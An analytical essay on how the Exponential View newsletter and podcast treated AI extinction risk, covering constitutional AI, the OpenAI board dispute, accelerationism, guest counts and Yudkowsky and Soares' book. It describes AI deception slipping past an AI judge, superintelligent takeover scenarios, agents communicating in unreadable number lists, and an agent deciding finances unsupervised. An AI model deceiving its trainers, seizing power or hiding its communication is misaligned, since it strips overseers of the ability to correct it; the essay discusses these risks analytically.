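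### Amodei on building AI safely

The *Exponentially with Azeem Azhar* episode *Can We Build Safe AI?* was about what safe AI might require. Amodei thought development was moving too fast but saw a way to build "helpful, honest and harmless AI models", according to Bloomberg Originals' *How to Make Sure Artificial Intelligence Doesnt Go Bad* (2024).

Amodei, once head of safety at OpenAI, quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune (2023), and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. The company soon raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. The obvious objection is that he thought the field was moving too fast while his company was helping to speed it up. Anthropic's usual answer is that less careful rivals would carry on without it, and that leading the field lets it push them to match its precautions. This argument holds only if the rivals would have gone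 nearly as fast without Anthropic, and if they copy its precautions as well as its products.

Neither published description of the episode includes Azhar's questions or details of Amodei's method, so readers can't tell from them how hard Azhar pressed him. Anthropic's best-known safety method at the time was constitutional AI, which its researchers had published in December 2022. Fortune called the company's chatbot, Claude, "self-governing" because of this method.

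The developers first write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, criticises each answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewrites. In a second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one that fits the principles better. The developers use those choices to train a scoring system, which rewards the model for harmless answers in further training. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful.

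The method lets outsiders read and debate the principles, and it means fewer people have to read disturbing material to label it. But the model learns to give answers that an AI judge approves of, and if the judge misses a subtle deception, the training rewards it. Good results on 2023 chatbots also couldn't show that the method would work on a system more capable than its judge. The extinction argument is mostly about such systems, so Amodei's optimism depended on later research as well as on what Anthropic had already built.

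### Altman and the OpenAI board dispute

In *What Future for AI?*, an episode of Exponentially with Azeem Azhar, Altman discussed how AI was evolving and how it would affect politics, education and inequality. The official description mentions only these social effects, but the conversation may also have covered extinction.

Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement that May. But they ran companies building the technology, and Khosla's firm had invested early in OpenAI, so none of the three was likely to argue that nobody should build it.

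In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Prospect, a British magazine, described an apparent dispute between doomers on the board and accelerationists. It said the doomers feared that advanced AI might decide to eliminate humanity, either to gain power or to prevent further environmental damage. Researchers who worry about extinction usually emphasize the first motive, gaining power, because power could help a system achieve almost any goal.

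That account oversimplifies the dispute. The directors said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal later attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. It is unclear how Exponential View covered the dispute at the time.

### The arguments for going faster

The newsletter's clearest case for speed came from a guest essay by Brian Williamson, a director at the consultancy Communications Chambers, which Azhar introduced in November 2025. In *How Europe outsourced its future to fear*, Williamson (2025) argued that Europe should abandon the precautionary principle, which EU law enshrines and which Lazar and colleagues had endorsed for future AI. In Azhar's summary, Williamson blamed Europe's relative decline in digital technology on "a precautionary reflex that treats inaction as the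 safest choice". Azhar did not say whether he agreed, and asked paying members for their views.

Williamson is right that delay does harm. If an AI system would find cancers that doctors miss, patients suffer while regulators deliberate. His argument is strongest where people can reverse a mistake, and weakest for existential risk. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century if all went well, and a one-year delay would lose one of those years, or 1% of the total. By this simple calculation, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one percentage point. The case for a particular delay therefore depends on how much it would lower that risk, which might be a lot for a year of testing and almost nothing for a year of paperwork.

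Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and runs Microsoft AI, argued for both caution and speed on the podcast *Azeem Azhar's Exponential View* in February 2026. He warned about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that seem to have feelings whether or not they do. According to the episode description, he and Azhar discussed why market forces push companies to build such systems and what an AI should never be allowed to say. They then spent about four minutes on "the counterintuitive case for going faster". Azhar called the conversation "prescient", which applies more to Suleyman's warning about apparent consciousness than to the case for speed.

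Accelerationism came up by name in October 2025, when Azhar interviewed Jordan Schneider, who runs the China-focused publication ChinaTalk. According to Exponential View, the chapter on different versions of accelerationism lasted less than a minute of the 45-minute episode. It followed a discussion of why China concentrates on deploying AI, which a country can do quickly without racing to build the most capable model. The next three minutes were about how societies will withstand rapid change, a question much closer to Azhar's exponential gap.

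### A year of podcast guests

Between 16 April 2025 and 16 April 2026, the podcast released 41 episodes. Azhar presented 20 of them alone, including a compilation of earlier interviews, and made one with his new executive editor, Greg Williams. The other 20 had outside guests:

| Main guest | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Company founders and executives | 10 | Suleyman; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; Aaron Levie of Box |
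| Economists | 3 | Paul Krugman; Tyler Cowen; Peter McCrory of Anthropic |
| Historians and analysts of geopolitics | 3 | Niall Ferguson; Dan Wang; Schneider |
| AI policy and trends researchers | 2 | Lennart Heim of RAND; Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI |
| Others | 2 | The engineer and writer Rohit Krishnan; a panel on who controls AI tools |

None of the descriptions presents a guest as committed to the view that AI is likely to cause extinction. Three of the guests worked for leading AI companies. Optimists are harder to count, because many guests were enthusiastic about some of AI's effects and worried about others. Suleyman, for example, had warned in a 2023 book that AI and synthetic biology could lead to catastrophe unless governments contained them.

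Cowen opposed the alarm more clearly than any other guest. In 2023 he had argued for going ahead with AI despite the possibility of existential risk. On the podcast in June 2025 he challenged Silicon Valley's forecasts of rapid growth and talked about how markets "aren't pricing in a radical AI future". Economists who make this argument say that people who expected extinction or enormous wealth soon would have less reason to save, which would push interest rates up. If rates haven't risen, investors must expect neither. This counts against accelerationists' promises as well as doomers' fears. But it is weak evidence about extinction, since few investors have studied the question and nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

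Some episodes did discuss catastrophe. Steve Hsu, a physicist and entrepreneur, spent about seven minutes of a 49-minute episode on what the public doesn't understand about AI's tail risk (unlikely outcomes with extreme consequences). Weil spent about two minutes on fears about AI. Heim's episode had a chapter of nearly 13 minutes on computing power and the concentration of power.

For the December 2025 compilation of what he called the year's "eureka" moments, Azhar chose Hsu on education and Schneider on accelerationism. Its four parts covered AI as a general-purpose technology, work, physical infrastructure, and the United States and China, and none was about safety.

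A panel in February 2026 asked whether people were in charge of their AI tools or the tools were in charge of them. The panellists were Nita Farahany, a law professor and philosopher; Eric Topol, a medical researcher; and Krishnan. Their topics included an AI agent that made a financial decision while its owner was driving, the loss of professional skills, and why AI harms are rarer than one might expect. The panel was mainly about people who could still take control but might lose the habit or the ability to do so, whereas in the debate about extinction, losing control usually means that nobody can correct or switch off an AI system.

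The count covers only about a sixth of the podcast's episodes and excludes the newsletter, so it can't establish the balance over ten years. Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the pause letter, appeared outside these twelve months, and other worried guests may have too. The episode descriptions list topics and times but not arguments, so they wouldn't show whether Azhar put the doomers' case to his guests himself. He doesn't necessarily endorse the guests he invites, and a business programme will naturally invite executives. Still, someone who relied on the podcast that year would have heard much more from people building or selling AI than from people who wanted to stop it.

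### The argument that got the least room

Two of the best-known statements of the case for alarm appeared in 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes rapid recursive self-improvement. In one of its two endings, AI systems exterminate humanity by about 2030. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

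Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers build modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, without designing its goals or understanding what they are. A superintelligence made this way would therefore probably have goals its developers didn't intend, and it would pursue them using resources that people need. It would be capable enough to defeat any resistance, so people could not recover from a first failure. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt development worldwide.

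Many critics reply that AI will improve in steps, so developers can find such failures in weaker systems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a fix that works on a weak system may fail on the first one strong enough to win, and that developers could not test it beforehand.

No podcast episode in the twelve-month count has either work in its title. In the week after the book came out, headlines on Exponential View's home page covered a possible AI bubble, China's power system, AI in biology and the falling value of degrees. The podcast followed with episodes on the disappointing reception of GPT-5 and the bubble. Azhar may still have discussed the book, since each Sunday edition covers many subjects. The count also begins about two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, when much of the early discussion was already over.

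### Azhar's own forecast of a gradual change

Azhar has given his own view on how AGI will arrive, which matters a great deal to this argument. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the take-off towards superintelligence had started and would feel manageable because people get used to each advance. Azhar discussed the essay for more than nine minutes in a solo episode titled as an explanation of "the problem with" it. The episode description does not include what he thought the problem was.

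His own forecast six months later was also of gradual change. "My bet remains that we won't experience AGI as a monolithic artefact," he wrote in Exponential View's *We are all spiky* (2025). He expected it to feel "more like a change in weather", with people slowly adjusting their idea of what counts as intelligent behaviour. In his earlier interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he agreed with Altman that AGI would matter less than people expect, at least initially.

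If Azhar is right, institutions will have more chances to learn from accidents with weaker systems, which favours the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares. But gradual change can also be dangerous. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason and with no obvious point at which to stop, until taking them back was impractical.

The host of The Cognitive Revolution worried that AI systems will naturally tend to communicate with one another in long lists of numbers instead of words, because it is more efficient. People can read a written message between two AI agents and notice that something is wrong, but they couldn't read the lists of numbers. A series of small improvements in efficiency might therefore leave developers much less able to supervise their systems. The summary of the interview attributes this concern to the host, not to Azhar.

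Azhar's essay offers a reason for confidence. Today's AI systems are "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others, but so are people, and he argued that we already know how to organise such minds. He called human society "one coordination machine for spiky minds", and his examples included a surgeon with no bedside manner. The comparison works well for AI systems that resemble specialist colleagues, but it is less reassuring for systems that act faster than any manager can follow. A hospital can also ask a second surgeon to check the first one's work, but copies of the same AI model tend to share weaknesses, so a second copy could easily miss the same mistake.
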